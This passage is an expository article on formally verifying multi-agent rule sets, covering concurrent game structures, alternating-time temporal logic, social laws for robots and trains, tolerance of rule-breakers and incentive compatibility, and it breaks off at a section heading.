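# Formal verification of rule sets for multi-agent systems: proving robustness and resistance to proxy gaming before simulation

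## Checking rules by proof before running them

A multi-agent system is a group of agents, such as robots, vehicles, bidding programs or people, that act in the same environment and affect one another's results. The agents often work for different owners, who may want different things. Designers therefore impose rules, such as who gives way at a crossing, the penalty for a late delivery, and who wins an auction and at what price. A rule set consists of all the restrictions, payments and penalties that a designer sets for the agents.

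Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. For a rule set, the requirement might be that two vehicles never collide, or that no bidder gains by lying. A designer can determine whether the rules meet the requirement before anyone builds the system, and can then check whether they still meet it when agents break the rules, collude, attack, or pursue a score instead of the goal it stands for. Researchers have applied this method to traffic laws, fines, auctions, a payment network, reward functions and, more recently, groups of language-model agents. The more familiar method is simulation, in which a designer programs some agents, runs them many times under the rules, and observes what happens.

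### Agents, states and strategies

*Robust Equilibria in Mean-Payoff Games* (Brenguier, 2013) gives a small example. A server sends files to two clients and keeps a table with two slots for clients who are waiting. The clients are the agents, which are the parts of a system that make their own choices. In each round, a client can wait or ask to connect. If both ask at once, a coin-matching game decides whose request came first, so each request is made as either "heads" or "tails". Each client therefore has three actions, which are to wait, request with heads, or request with tails. A joint action is one choice of action by every agent at the same moment, so this example has 3 × 3 = 9 joint actions. The state is whatever the model records between choices, in this case which client occupies which slot and which instruction the server is executing.

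A model with these ingredients is called a concurrent game structure. The definition has barely changed since Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002) gave it in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*. The structure consists of a finite set of agents, a finite set of states, a list of the facts true in each state, the actions open to each agent in each state (always at least one), and a function that gives the next state for every state and joint action.

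A strategy specifies an agent's action in every situation it can meet. For example, "Reconnect as soon as the server closes my connection" is a strategy. In the general definition, the action may depend on the whole sequence of states so far, while in a memoryless strategy it depends only on the current state.

The rule set in this example is the server's program, in which Brenguier leaves two decisions open. When a request arrives and slot one is full, the server can put any newcomer into slot two, or only a client different from the one in slot one. When it sends files, the server can check slot two only if slot one is empty, or check it on every pass. Three of the four combinations fail, which can be shown without running the server. If the server checks slot two only when slot one is empty, a client can reconnect as soon as its connection closes, take slot one again and keep the other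 client waiting. If the server checks both slots but accepts duplicate requests, client 1 can connect a second time after client 2 and overwrite client 2's place. The remaining design refuses duplicates and checks both slots, and Brenguier cautiously suggests that it may work best.

### Forbidding an action or changing what it costs

Refusing a duplicate request makes a certain behaviour impossible. Alechina, Dastani and Logan call this regimentation in the *Journal of Applied Logics* issue *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018). Regimentation removes actions from the model, which makes some paths inaccessible, in the terms of *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018). A social law is a rule set that works only by regimentation, forbidding certain actions in certain states.

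The other way is to leave the action available and change the payoff. In *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2023), the designer imposes a tax τ whose size depends on the state and the joint action. The taxed game has the same states, actions and transitions as the original, and only the cost function changes, from C to C + τ.

Regimentation restricts agents' freedom, and if the designer cannot build the rule into the agents, it requires control over the effects of their actions, such as the power to discard a message or undo a move. Sanctions require that someone can observe the violation. Alechina and colleagues point out that a traffic system can fine speeding drivers only if it can observe their speed. Sanctions also influence only the agents that care about them. Hyland and colleagues assume that every agent values its goal above any saving,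 with a utility of at least 1 if it reaches the goal and at most 0 if it does not, whatever the costs. In their model, a tax cannot make an agent give up its goal and can only influence its choice among courses of action that serve the goal equally well.

### 3.5 billion histories

Suppose two agents with three actions each, like the clients above, interact for ten rounds. Each round has 9 joint actions, so there are 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, possible histories. A million simulated runs cover at most 0.03% of them. Over twenty rounds there are about 1.2 × 10^19 possible histories, and a million runs cover at most about one in 12 trillion.

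Random simulation can find common failures but can easily miss rare ones. If one history in a hundred goes wrong, a hundred random runs have about a 63% chance of including a bad one, and nobody needs a proof to find the fault. If the failure takes one exact sequence of ten joint actions, a million random runs have roughly three chances in ten thousand of hitting it. Agents who profit from a failure, however, will search for it deliberately. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) argues that when a service runs on machines with many different owners, the designer has to prove that the protocol meets its goals against every strategy that the stated model of the adversary allows. Testing the protocol against attacks the designer has thought of is not enough, because participants may come up with "arbitrarily subtle tactics".

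An exhaustive check is feasible despite the vast number of possible histories because many histories pass through the same state, and what can happen from there on is the same for all of them. The check therefore needs to cover each state's transitions only once. A model with 50 states and 9 joint actions in each has 450 transitions, however many rounds the agents play, and a computer can check them almost instantly.

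The proof covers only the model. Brenguier's game has two clients, and the server's table has two slots. If three clients try to connect at the same time, one may lose its place and have to reconnect later, and no theorem about the two-client game rules this out. A simulation of the actual program with three clients would probably show the problem quickly. Simulation can also handle things that are hard to represent in a finite model, such as physical movement or the behaviour of a trained neural network. So there is a case for doing both, but only the proof can support a claim that no agent can ever do a particular thing.

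### Three kinds of software

Model checking automates the exhaustive search. The user supplies a finite model and a requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time ("always", "eventually", "until"). The program either confirms the requirement or returns a counterexample, which *Model Checking*, the 2007 Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, describes as an execution that shows the source of the problem. The counterexample is often the more useful result for a rule designer because it shows the loophole step by step. The main obstacle is the number of states. Thirty yes-or-no variables give 2^30 states, over a billion, and each further variable doubles that number. Clarke's own award lecture, *Model Checking – My 27-year Quest to Overcome the State Explosion Problem*, is named after this difficulty. Industry nonetheless uses the method routinely.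 Engineers at Amazon Web Services have used it since 2011, according to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, and *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, by Brooker and Desai, describes the specification language TLA+ as central to that work.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver determines whether any values make a formula true, where the formula may mix logic with arithmetic. Suppose a driver gains an amount g of at most 10 by breaking a rule, a camera catches offences with a probability p of at least 0.2, and the fine is 40. To check whether breaking the rule can be profitable on average, the designer enters the conditions g ≤ 10, p ≥ 0.2 and g − 40p > 0. The solver returns, for example, g = 10 and p = 0.2, which give an expected profit of 2. With a fine of 60, the solver finds that no such values exist, which proves that breaking the rule is unprofitable on average for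 all of the infinitely many combinations of g and p in these ranges.

Questions about strategies can take the same form. For strategies that randomise but have no memory, Brenguier uses a real variable for the probability that each agent takes each action in each state. The probabilities must be non-negative and add up to 1 for each agent in each state, and equations and inequalities in these variables express the payoffs and the possible gains from deviating. But if strategies can both randomise and use memory, no algorithm can decide in general whether an equilibrium (a stable combination of strategies, discussed below) exists, even for three agents.

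A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, checks a proof that a person or another program has written. It accepts a theorem only if every step of the proof follows logically from the definitions, the axioms and earlier theorems. This usually takes more work than running a model checker, but a theorem can hold for any number of agents and every possible bid, while an ordinary model checker needs a fixed and finite model. A person still has to read the definitions, because a proof assistant cannot check whether they describe the auction or the network that the designer had in mind.

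### What a coalition can ensure

Older temporal logics can express that something happens in every possible execution, or in at least one, but a rule designer often needs to know what an agent or group can bring about without the others' help. Alur and colleagues introduced alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which has an operator for this. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that coalition A can ensure φ: there are strategies, one for each member of A, such that φ holds on every path that can result when the members follow them, whatever the other agents do. A coalition can be any group of agents, including a single agent or the empty group. If it is empty, the formula means that φ holds whatever anybody does.

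The railway example has four states. A train outside a gate can stay away or request entry. The controller can grant the request, deny it or delay the decision. After a grant, the train can enter or give up its permission. Once the train is inside, the controller can keep the gate closed or reopen it to new requests.

A model checker can determine whether the train can ensure that it eventually gets in by working backwards from the goal. It starts with a set containing only the state "inside", then repeatedly adds every state from which the train can force the next state to be in the set. The first pass adds "granted". The second adds nothing, because in "requested" the controller chooses and may refuse, and from "outside" the train can reach only "outside" and "requested". The set has stopped growing and does not contain the starting state, so the train cannot ensure that it gets in. If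 the train and controller act as one coalition, the same procedure adds all four states, so together they can ensure that the train enters. The controller alone can keep the train out by never granting a request.

Adding a rule that forbids the controller to deny or delay entry lets the train ensure entry but removes the controller's power to keep it out. A designer who checked only the first formula would miss this loss.

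For ATL, the running time of such a check grows in proportion to the size of the model times the length of the formula, although the model itself may be enormous. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) names MCMAS, STV and VITAMIN as tools that implement ATL or a close relative, and lists applications to electronic voting, autonomous submarines and smart contracts.

Ability also depends on what an agent can see when it chooses. Alur and colleagues describe a process that sets a variable x while its environment sets a variable y. They compare an environment that must choose y independently of the new x with one that can make y depend on it. The environment can ensure that x and y stay equal only if it can react to the new x. Both versions allow exactly the same sequences of states, so a log of states from simulated runs would not be enough to tell them apart.

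### What agents gain

ATL allows the agents outside the coalition to do anything, including things that would only hurt themselves. This is a good assumption for attackers but a poor one for customers. *Rational Verification* (Abate, Gutierrez and colleagues) uses eBay as an example. Every auction there has a deadline, and bidders try to wait until the last possible moment to bid, which is called sniping. A check of what the software permits will find late bids only as one possibility among many, so the check has to include what bidders want in order to predict them.

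The usual way to include it is Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Abate and colleagues ask whether a requirement holds in some equilibrium of the game or in all of them. The difference matters because a game can have several equilibria, and the agents may settle into a bad one. A game can also have no equilibrium, in which case the requirement holds "in all equilibria" only because there are none to violate it. These checks take far more computation than ATL checks. For agents with goals in temporal logic, the worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the size n of the problem, so it grows roughly like 2^(2^n), which is about 4 billion at n = 5.

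Rules are incentive compatible when each agent does best by following the intended behaviour. This may hold only as long as everyone else complies, which describes a Nash equilibrium, or it may hold whatever the others do, which is a much stronger claim. Aiyer and colleagues distinguish incentive compatibility from a looser guarantee that the service still works even if self-interested participants deviate from the protocol whenever it suits them.

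### Five assumptions about agents

Every proof about a rule set assumes something about how far agents will depart from the rules. A property is robust if it still holds under a stated kind of departure, so the meaning of "robust" depends on that assumption.

| Assumption | What the agents may do | What "robust" means |
|---|---|---|
| All comply | Follow the rules, with free choice among the permitted actions | Nothing yet, since there is no departure to survive |
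| Some fail to comply | Break the rules, by choice or by accident | The property survives a stated number or selection of rule-breakers |
| Each maximises its payoff | Depart whenever this pays the agent itself | No single agent gains by departing, or the property holds in equilibrium |
| Groups collude | Depart together, on a common plan | No coalition up to a stated size gains |
| Some are Byzantine | Anything at all, through fault, malice or irrationality | The other agents keep the property, or their payoffs, up to a stated number of Byzantine agents |

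Rules that withstand collusion can still fail when one agent is faulty, so the table should not be read as a scale. Two small games in Halpern's *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) show why. In one of them, each player picks 0 or 1. If all pick 0, everyone gets 1. If exactly two pick 1, those two get 2 and the rest get 0. In every other case, everyone gets 0. Everyone picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. But any two players can double their payoff by switching together.

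In the other game, agents bargain. If all of them stay, each gets 2. An agent who leaves gets 1, and if anyone leaves, those who stay get 0. No coalition of any size gains by leaving, so collusion is not a threat. But if even one agent leaves because of a crash or a misunderstanding, everyone who stays gets 0.

Halpern calls an equilibrium k-resilient if it tolerates deviations by coalitions of up to k players, and calls a combination of strategies t-immune if up to t deviators cannot make the others worse off. A (k,t)-robust equilibrium is both k-resilient and t-immune, and a Nash equilibrium is the (1,0) case. For other values of k and t, a robust equilibrium may not exist. Immunity is demanding because, as *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) stresses, the designer doesn't know who the t agents are or what they will do. Brenguier relaxes immunity by allowing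 each player who does not deviate to lose up to r.

Papers also differ on what it means for a coalition to gain. Brenguier counts a coalition as defeating the rules if at least one member ends up better off, whereas *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* requires every member to do better. Brenguier's test is safer when colluders can pay each other, because a member who gains can compensate those who lose.

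Actual designs mix these assumptions, and the value of a proof depends on the details. Aiyer and colleagues built a service whose members store backups for one another. They assume that rational members do not collude, so colluders count as Byzantine, and at most (n − 2)/3 of the n members may be Byzantine. For a dormitory of 500 students, one of the groups they had in mind, the limit is 166. If 170 students collude, the guarantee no longer holds, even if they only want to save disk space.

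Agents can also follow every rule and still defeat the rules' purpose, because rules can reward only what somebody measures. The measure that earns agents their reward is called a proxy. It stands in for the true objective, which is the outcome the designer wants. A proxy is hackable when some change in behaviour raises it while lowering the true objective.

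## Traffic rules for robots and trains: social laws written in logic

In the early 1990s a project at Stanford University aimed to put about a hundred mobile robots into a planned building, with members of the department programming them individually. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, use the project to explain why somebody should set traffic rules beforehand. No single programmer controls all the robots, and the set of robots changes over time. Robots that resolve each conflict as it arises, by negotiating or by appealing to a central controller, may end up doing so at every step. But if every programmer makes their robots keep to the right of the path, and can count on the others to do the same, the robots avoid head-on collisions without negotiating.

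### Robots on a grid

Their test case is a grid of n × n cells with m robots on it. At each step a robot stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring cell, and two robots in the same cell count as a collision. Destinations arrive at random times. A move takes one unit of time and one of energy, except for the first move after a stop, which takes c > 1 units of each.

Suppose first that the robots cannot sense each other. The law then makes every robot move constantly along one closed loop that passes through all the cells. Since they all advance one cell at a time, the gaps between them never change and they cannot collide. But trips can be very long. On a 1,000 × 1,000 grid the loop has a million cells, and a robot whose destination lies just behind it has to go almost all the way round. The law also fixes every move, so the robot's programmer has nothing left to plan.

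A better law is possible if each robot can see others one cell away and there are few robots relative to the size of the grid (m of the order of √n). Shoham and Tennenholtz lay a coarse network of one-way streets over the grid, with neighbouring streets running in opposite directions. The first robot to reach a junction goes first, and robots in columns have priority in a tie. Blocks of 2m × 2m cells lie between the streets. A robot with a destination inside a block enters at one corner, drives along the bottom row, waits for a set time, and then crosses to the far corner, getting closer to it with every step. Two robots that entered at different times are therefore always at different distances from the far corner, so they can never be in the same cell.

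Under this law, a robot that would need t steps alone can arrive within t + 2n steps, plus a term that becomes negligible as the grid grows. On the large grid, a trip that would take 1,000 steps alone takes roughly 3,000, whereas the snake could take a million. Most of the delay comes from the wait inside the block, when the robot can switch its engine off, so long trips use hardly any extra energy.

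Shoham and Tennenholtz designed these laws by hand for one layout. *Determination of Social Laws for Multiagent Mobilization* (Onn and Tennenholtz, 1997) later gave an algorithm that produces traffic laws for any network that stays connected when any one junction is removed.

### When a law is useful

In the general definition, which is not limited to grids, a constraint pairs an action with a condition under which the law forbids it, and a social law is a set of such constraints. The designer chooses focal states, the situations that agents may start from or want to reach. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent in one has a legal plan that is certain to take it to the other, whatever other agents do within the law.

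Each new restriction in a social law makes the other agents more predictable, which helps an agent plan, but it also takes away one of that agent's own options. Moses and Tennenholtz (1995), in *Artificial Social Systems*, call finding a good compromise the golden mean problem and regard it as the central problem in designing such laws.

Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law, or establishing that none exists, is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed solution to a problem in the class NP in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method that solves every instance of one.

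The proof turns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a question about laws. Solving the puzzle means making each variable in a formula true or false so that every clause, such as "x or y or not z", holds. Shoham and Tennenholtz construct an agent that has to pass through one state for each clause. To get past the clause above, it can use action x, action y or action not-z. But action x works only if the law forbids action not-x, much as a left turn succeeds only if the law keeps other cars out of the junction. A law that lets the agent reach the end must therefore forbid either x or not-x throughout, and likewise for every other variable, so finding such a law amounts to solving the puzzle.

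They also identify two cases solvable in polynomial time. One requires a small number of possible transitions from each state (at most of the order of log n, where n is now the number of states) and three further conditions: a fixed number of focal states, plans that always pass through the same sequence of states, and very short plans. Dropping any one of these three makes the problem NP-complete again. Plan length is limited to the order of log n / log log n, which for a million states is about five steps times some constant, while a robot crossing the large grid from corner to corner needs 1,998.

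The other tractable case, which looks more practical, covers agents whose state consists of a few separate components, such as a robot's location, its orientation and the position of its arm. Each component can take only a fixed number of values, and only a fixed number of laws affect how it changes. A rule about closing windows, for instance, does not affect where the robot's next move takes it.

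Moses and Tennenholtz reach the same NP-completeness result in a similar model and find it encouraging. If a designer proposes a law together with the plans it is supposed to allow, a computer can quickly verify them together. Trial and error is then a reasonable way to design laws, because the designer does it once, before the system starts, and has far more time than a robot deciding what to do at a junction.

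### The objective as a formula

"Useful" covers one kind of requirement, that agents can get from place to place. Moses and Tennenholtz require that, if everybody obeys, the world never leaves a set of acceptable states and every agent can always reach any goal on a list of acceptable goals. The first requirement corresponds to what computer scientists call safety (nothing bad ever happens), and the second to liveness (something good can still happen).

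van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge, in *Social Laws in Alternating Time* (2007), let the designer write the requirement in ATL, the logic of what coalitions can ensure. Their social law is a pair (φ, β). The objective φ is an ATL formula. The behavioural constraint β lists, for each action, the states in which an agent may not take it. Implementing β in a model S means deleting every transition that involves a forbidden action, and the result is a smaller model, S † β. The constraint has to be reasonable, in the sense that every agent keeps at least one action in every state.

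The law is effective if its objective holds for ever in the smaller model, starting from the initial state q₀:

S † β, q₀ ⊨ ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩□φ

The sign □ means "always". Since the coalition is empty, φ must hold at every point of every remaining path. Three problems follow from this definition.

| Problem | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Does this law guarantee this objective? | Polynomial time |
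| Feasibility | Does any law guarantee this objective? | NP-complete for ATL objectives; polynomial if the objective only describes single states |
| Synthesis | Produce such a law, or report that none exists | NP-hard in general; polynomial if the objective only describes single states |

Checking whether a given social law is effective is easy because it is ordinary ATL model checking on the smaller model. Feasibility, the problem of deciding whether an effective law exists, is NP-complete even for objectives that concern only what happens on all paths.

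Because a social law only deletes transitions, it cannot create new paths, and anything that held on every path before the law still holds on every path after it. So once a designer has proved that collisions never happen, further prohibitions cannot undo the proof. The powers of individual agents can grow or shrink, as with the railway controller that lost its power to keep a train out, so the designer has to check them again after each amendment.

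### Two trains and a tunnel

Van der Hoek and colleagues illustrate all this with an eastbound and a westbound train, which have separate tracks except in a narrow tunnel. Each train is away from the tunnel, waiting at the entrance, or in the tunnel. At each step it either stays still or moves to the next position, returning from the tunnel to "away". Two trains with three positions each give nine states, and two actions each give four joint actions.

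Atkinson and Bench-Capon set out all the transitions in *Co-ordination and Co-operation in Agent Systems*. In the table below, the eastbound train always comes first. If neither train moves, the state stays the same.

| State | Only westbound moves | Only eastbound moves | Both move |
|---|---|---|---|
| away, away | away, waiting | waiting, away | waiting, waiting |
| away, waiting | away, in | waiting, waiting | waiting, in |
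| away, in | away, away | waiting, in | waiting, away |
| waiting, away | waiting, waiting | in, away | in, waiting |
| in, away | in, waiting | away, away | away, waiting |
| waiting, waiting | waiting, in | in, waiting | **collision** |
| waiting, in | waiting, away | **collision** | in, away |
| in, waiting | **collision** | away, waiting | away, in |

The ninth state is the collision, with both trains in the tunnel, and no transition leads out of it. The trains start in "away, away". If both move whenever they can, they collide on the second step.

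The obvious objective is that the trains are never in the tunnel together:

O₁ = ¬(in_E ∧ in_W)

The table has only three entries that lead to a collision, and the law β₁ blocks each of them with one prohibition. When both trains are waiting, the eastbound train may not move. The other two prohibitions, one for each train, stop a waiting train from moving while the other is in the tunnel. Without these moves, no path from the starting state reaches the collision, so β₁ is effective for O₁.

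The law also deletes three joint actions that do no harm in the model. For example, it stops the eastbound train from entering the tunnel as the westbound train leaves. A law restricts each train separately, and the eastbound train has no guarantee that the other will leave. Real trains that did this would also meet head-on at the western end of the tunnel, which the model cannot represent.

A second law, β₂, forbids either train to move in any state. It is reasonable in the technical sense, because the trains can still stay where they are. They never collide, so β₂ is as effective for O₁ as β₁ is. The proof is correct, but the railway is useless. The flaw is in the objective, which specifies only what must not happen, and a system in which nothing happens always satisfies such an objective.

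Van der Hoek and colleagues therefore strengthen the objective. O₂ consists of O₁ and three conditions for each train i, where ◊ means "eventually" and ○ means "at the next step":

- away_i → ⟨⟨i⟩⟩◊waiting_i: a train that is away can make sure that it gets to the entrance.
- waiting_i → ⟨⟨i⟩⟩◊(in_i ∧ O₁): a waiting train can make sure that it gets into the tunnel without a collision.
- in_i → ⟨⟨i⟩⟩○away_i: a train in the tunnel can leave at the next step.

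The ban on all movement fails the first condition. β₁ also fails, because the westbound train may stop in the tunnel forever while the eastbound train waits outside. Van der Hoek and colleagues add a rule against lingering in the tunnel and state that the resulting law is effective for O₂.

That law still has a gap when checked against the table. When both trains are waiting, the eastbound train may not move, but the westbound train does not have to. If the westbound train stays at the entrance forever, so must the eastbound train, which breaks the second condition. Prohibiting the westbound train from staying still when both trains are waiting solves this. The only path from "waiting, waiting" then leads to "waiting, in" and on to "waiting, away", where the eastbound train is free to enter. The eastbound train is in the tunnel after three steps, and a waiting westbound train never needs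 more than two. All the conditions of O₂ now hold in every state that the trains can reach. The gap is easy to miss by eye because people assume that a train with right of way will use it, but a model checker would have reported it as a counterexample.

### Letting a program find the law

Even this tiny railway has 3^16, or about 43 million, reasonable laws. In each of the eight collision-free states, a law can allow each train both of its actions or only one of the two, which makes three options per train. Every further state of this kind multiplies the number of laws by nine. A computer can check any one law almost instantly, but in the worst case, every known method for finding one that works requires a search that grows exponentially.

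Finding a law is simpler when the objective only describes single states, as O₁ does. Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that such a law exists exactly when all the agents, acting as one coalition, could keep the objective true forever. An ordinary model checker can check this, and the joint strategy it finds can serve as the law if the designer forbids everything else. However, both trains always staying still is a joint strategy that satisfies O₁, so a designer who asks only for a law against collisions may get β₂ from the program.

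The shortcut fails when the objective refers to what agents are able to do. Suppose the designer wants the eastbound train to always stay out of the tunnel but always be able to enter it. Without any law, the two trains can cooperate to achieve this, since the eastbound train can choose to stay out. No law can guarantee it, because a law can only ensure that the train stays out by removing its ability to enter.

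Objectives can also refer to the law itself. If the designer requires no collisions and that both trains may always move, no law meets the objective, since both trains can move twice and crash. If only one of them must always be free to move, such a law exists, but the simplest one never lets the other train move, so this objective also needs a liveness condition.

Later work makes the rules more expressive. Galimullin and Kuijer, in *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, allow any ATL formula as the condition under which an action is legal, and show that synthesis remains NP-complete. When several laws would work, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, compare them by how little they restrict and how simple they are. More recent work on logics treats finding the least restrictive law as a separate problem.

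### Assuming that everyone obeys

All of these results depend on agents obeying the laws. Shoham and Tennenholtz say so and leave the question "How vulnerable is the society to rogue agents?" for later work. Moses and Tennenholtz also assume that agents conform to every law, and they name incentives as one of the most challenging directions for future work.

It is sometimes fairly safe to assume that agents will obey a law. Atkinson and Bench-Capon consider two trains that each value their own safety above progress. Without a law, both wait at the entrance forever because neither can rely on the other to stay put. A law that lets the westbound train go first helps both, so neither has much reason to break it unless it is reckless. But if a pedestrian replaces one train and the law gives the pedestrian priority, the remaining train is in no danger from a collision and gains nothing by waiting.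 Tennenholtz (1998) looks for stable social laws, which make it irrational for an agent to deviate. Such laws deter rational agents from breaking the rules deliberately, but they don't prevent mistakes such as a driver missing a signal.

A single violation of the final law above can cause a collision in the tunnel. Suppose both trains are waiting and the eastbound train moves when it should not. The law obliges the westbound train to move at the same step, so they collide, whereas two cautious trains without any law would still be waiting at the entrance. The effectiveness check cannot detect this danger, because implementing the law removes the eastbound train's illegal move from the model before the check begins. Finding out how many such violations a law can withstand requires a model that includes them.

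## How many rule-breakers a set of rules can tolerate

Suppose only one of the two trains obeys the final law, and the model includes every move of the other train, legal or not. If the eastbound train obeys, the trains never collide, because the law forbids it from entering the tunnel while the westbound train is waiting or inside, and from staying in the tunnel instead of leaving. A collision would require one of these moves. If only the westbound train obeys, the two can crash on the second step. Safety therefore depends only on the eastbound train, but progress depends on both, because a westbound train that ignores the law can again hold up the eastbound one.

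The same method works for any social law. The designer deletes the forbidden moves of compliant agents, keeps all moves of the other agents, and checks again whether the objective holds.

### Obligations under a named rule set

Stating such claims formally requires a logic that can refer to the rules. In *On the Logic of Normative Systems* (2007), Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues add the name of a rule set to the temporal operators. The formula O_η◊φ means that "eventually φ" is obligatory under the rule set η. It is true if φ eventually holds on every path that contains no step forbidden by η. P_η◊φ means that "eventually φ" is permitted, and it is true if φ eventually holds on at least one such path. If a rule set forbids nothing, O and P become the ordinary operators "on every path" and "on some path".

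"Obligatory" here describes what happens if everyone obeys, so anything that would happen on every path anyway counts as obligatory under every rule set. This definition makes it possible to compare two rule sets in one formula, for example to express that collisions never happen under η but can happen under a weaker alternative.

The logic cannot express who complies, because its formulas do not refer to agents. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009), in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, introduce a logic that can. They expect some non-compliance in any large system, since some agents may miss the rules when a message fails, some may choose to ignore them, and some may be computer viruses. In their logic, [P]φ means that φ holds whenever the agents who comply form a group with property P, such as "includes agent a" or "has at least three members".

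### Four people and one printer

The main example is a conference with one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Four people take turns to pick things up or put them down. Person a needs the printer and a PC, b needs the printer and a scanner, c needs a scanner and a PC, and d needs only a scanner.

Under the background rules, everyone takes only what they need, one item per turn and never two of a kind, and takes a needed item if one is free. The example also requires people to keep what they have until they have everything they need, but its formal definition omits this rule. Without it, agent a could swap the PC for the printer and back forever without holding both, even if all four agents obeyed every rule in the definition.

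Rule η, which some people may break, requires anyone who has everything they need to return it all on their next turn. The objective is for each person to keep getting everything they need at once.

If either a or b ignores η, that agent can keep the printer forever and the other never gets it. Even if both comply, c and d may each keep a scanner. Then b waits forever for a scanner, possibly while holding the printer that a needs. If either c or d also complies, one scanner is returned repeatedly and everyone gets a turn.

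Ågotnes and colleagues call a group C sufficient if the rules achieve the objective φ whenever at least the members of C comply:

K † (η ↾ C′) ⊨ φ for every group C′ that contains C

Here K is the model, and η ↾ C′ is the part of η that restricts the members of C′. A group is necessary if every group whose compliance achieves the objective includes it. In the example, {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} are sufficient and {a, b} is necessary.

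A designer who does not know which agents will break the rules needs to know how many must comply. A rule set is k-sufficient if compliance by any k agents is enough to achieve the objective, k-necessary if compliance by fewer than k is never enough, and k-robust if it is both. Because k counts the agents who comply, a higher k means a more fragile rule set when the total number of agents is the same. Ågotnes and colleagues use "resilience" for the largest number of rule-breakers, whoever they are, that the rules can tolerate.

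| Users | Smallest sufficient groups | Necessary people | Rule-breakers tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c and d, with the needs above | {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} | a and b | 0 |
| b, c and d, after a has left | Any two | None | 1 |
| Four people who each need only a PC | Any two | None | 2 |

The original system has a resilience of 0, even though it works when d breaks the rule, because resilience is based on the worst choice of rule-breaker. It is also not k-robust for any k, since some groups of three are enough and others are not. The other two systems are both 2-robust, but one tolerates a single rule-breaker and the other tolerates two.

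Some guarantees depend on combinations of agents that neither a list of key agents nor a number can describe. An engineer might claim that a boiler will not overheat as long as at least one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works. The logic can state this condition exactly, and a model checker can test whether a group's compliance keeps the boiler safe if and only if the group satisfies it.

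All these definitions count agents, so an agent that breaks a rule once counts the same as one that breaks it at every opportunity. French and colleagues, whose logic Ågotnes and colleagues compare with their own, instead count illegal steps and ask what remains true after at most one. Counting steps suits accidental violations better, though the train law fails even this milder test.

### The cost of checking every group

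Deciding whether a group is sufficient is co-NP-complete in general. A failure is easy to confirm once the group that causes it is known, but no known polynomial-time method can always rule out all failures. The difficulty comes from the number of groups. In the proof, each agent stands for one variable of a logical formula, which is true if the agent breaks the rules and false if it complies. The rules work for every possible group of compliers exactly when the formula is true for every combination of values.

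Checking C alone is enough when the objective describes what happens on every path, because additional compliance only deletes moves and so cannot create a bad path. The check then takes polynomial time. If the objective requires something to remain possible, however, additional compliance can remove that possibility, so checking C alone is insufficient. For example, if an emergency route runs through a lane that the law closes, the route may stay open only while somebody ignores the closure.

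Suppose a designer wants to prove that a law for 20 agents tolerates any five rule-breakers. For an objective about every path, the designer only needs to check each group of 15 compliers, which takes 15,504 runs of a model checker. Other objectives also require checking the larger groups, which brings the total to 21,700 runs. That is tedious but feasible for a small model. With 100 agents and 20 rule-breakers, the number of groups exceeds 10^20.

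Under standard assumptions, finding a law that works whenever a given reliable group complies is harder still. The problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which means roughly that the designer has to search through all possible laws and check, for each one, whether any group of rule-breakers could defeat it.

### Whether compliance pays

Resilience measures how many rule-breakers a system can withstand, but not how many to expect. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that a system should treat rule-breakers differently depending on the kind of disobedience. Their system sanctions some violations but also records them as a sign that the rules may need reform. It sanctions trolls too, but ignores them when considering reforms. To predict violations, however, a designer needs to model what agents want.

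*Normative System Games* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2007) treats compliance as a choice each agent makes before the system starts. In its example, two agents share one resource, and whoever has it can keep it or hand it over. Each agent ranks nine goals, from 0 (met by any outcome) to 8 (always having the resource). An agent's utility is the number of the highest goal that is certain to hold, whichever agent starts with the resource.

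Without rules, each agent has a utility of 4, because it always remains possible for it to get the resource. If both follow a rule to hand the resource over immediately, each is sure to get it repeatedly, and both utilities rise to 6. The table shows each agent's gain over having no rules, with agent 1 first.

| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 complies | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
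| Agent 1 defects | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both agents prefer universal compliance to having no rule. But when one agent complies, the other gains 3 by defecting and only 2 by complying, so universal compliance is not a Nash equilibrium. The other three outcomes are all Nash equilibria. An agent that complies alone is no worse off than it would be without the rule, so it has nothing to gain by defecting too.

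Ågotnes and colleagues call a rule set a Nash implementation if universal compliance is an equilibrium. Checking a given rule set takes polynomial time, since the designer only has to compare each agent's utility when everyone complies with what it would get by defecting alone. Deciding whether a non-empty Nash implementation exists is NP-complete, even with two agents.

A rule can pass this test and still be unfair. Suppose a rule obliges agent 1 to hand the resource over and forbids agent 2 ever to give it back. Agent 1's utility then falls from 4 to 0 and agent 2's rises to 8. Agent 1 still gains nothing by defecting alone, because agent 2 might start with the resource and would then keep it forever. Under the utilities Ågotnes and colleagues list, this rule is a Nash implementation but the rule that benefits both agents is not, so a designer has to check the objective separately from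 the incentives.

### Deviating together

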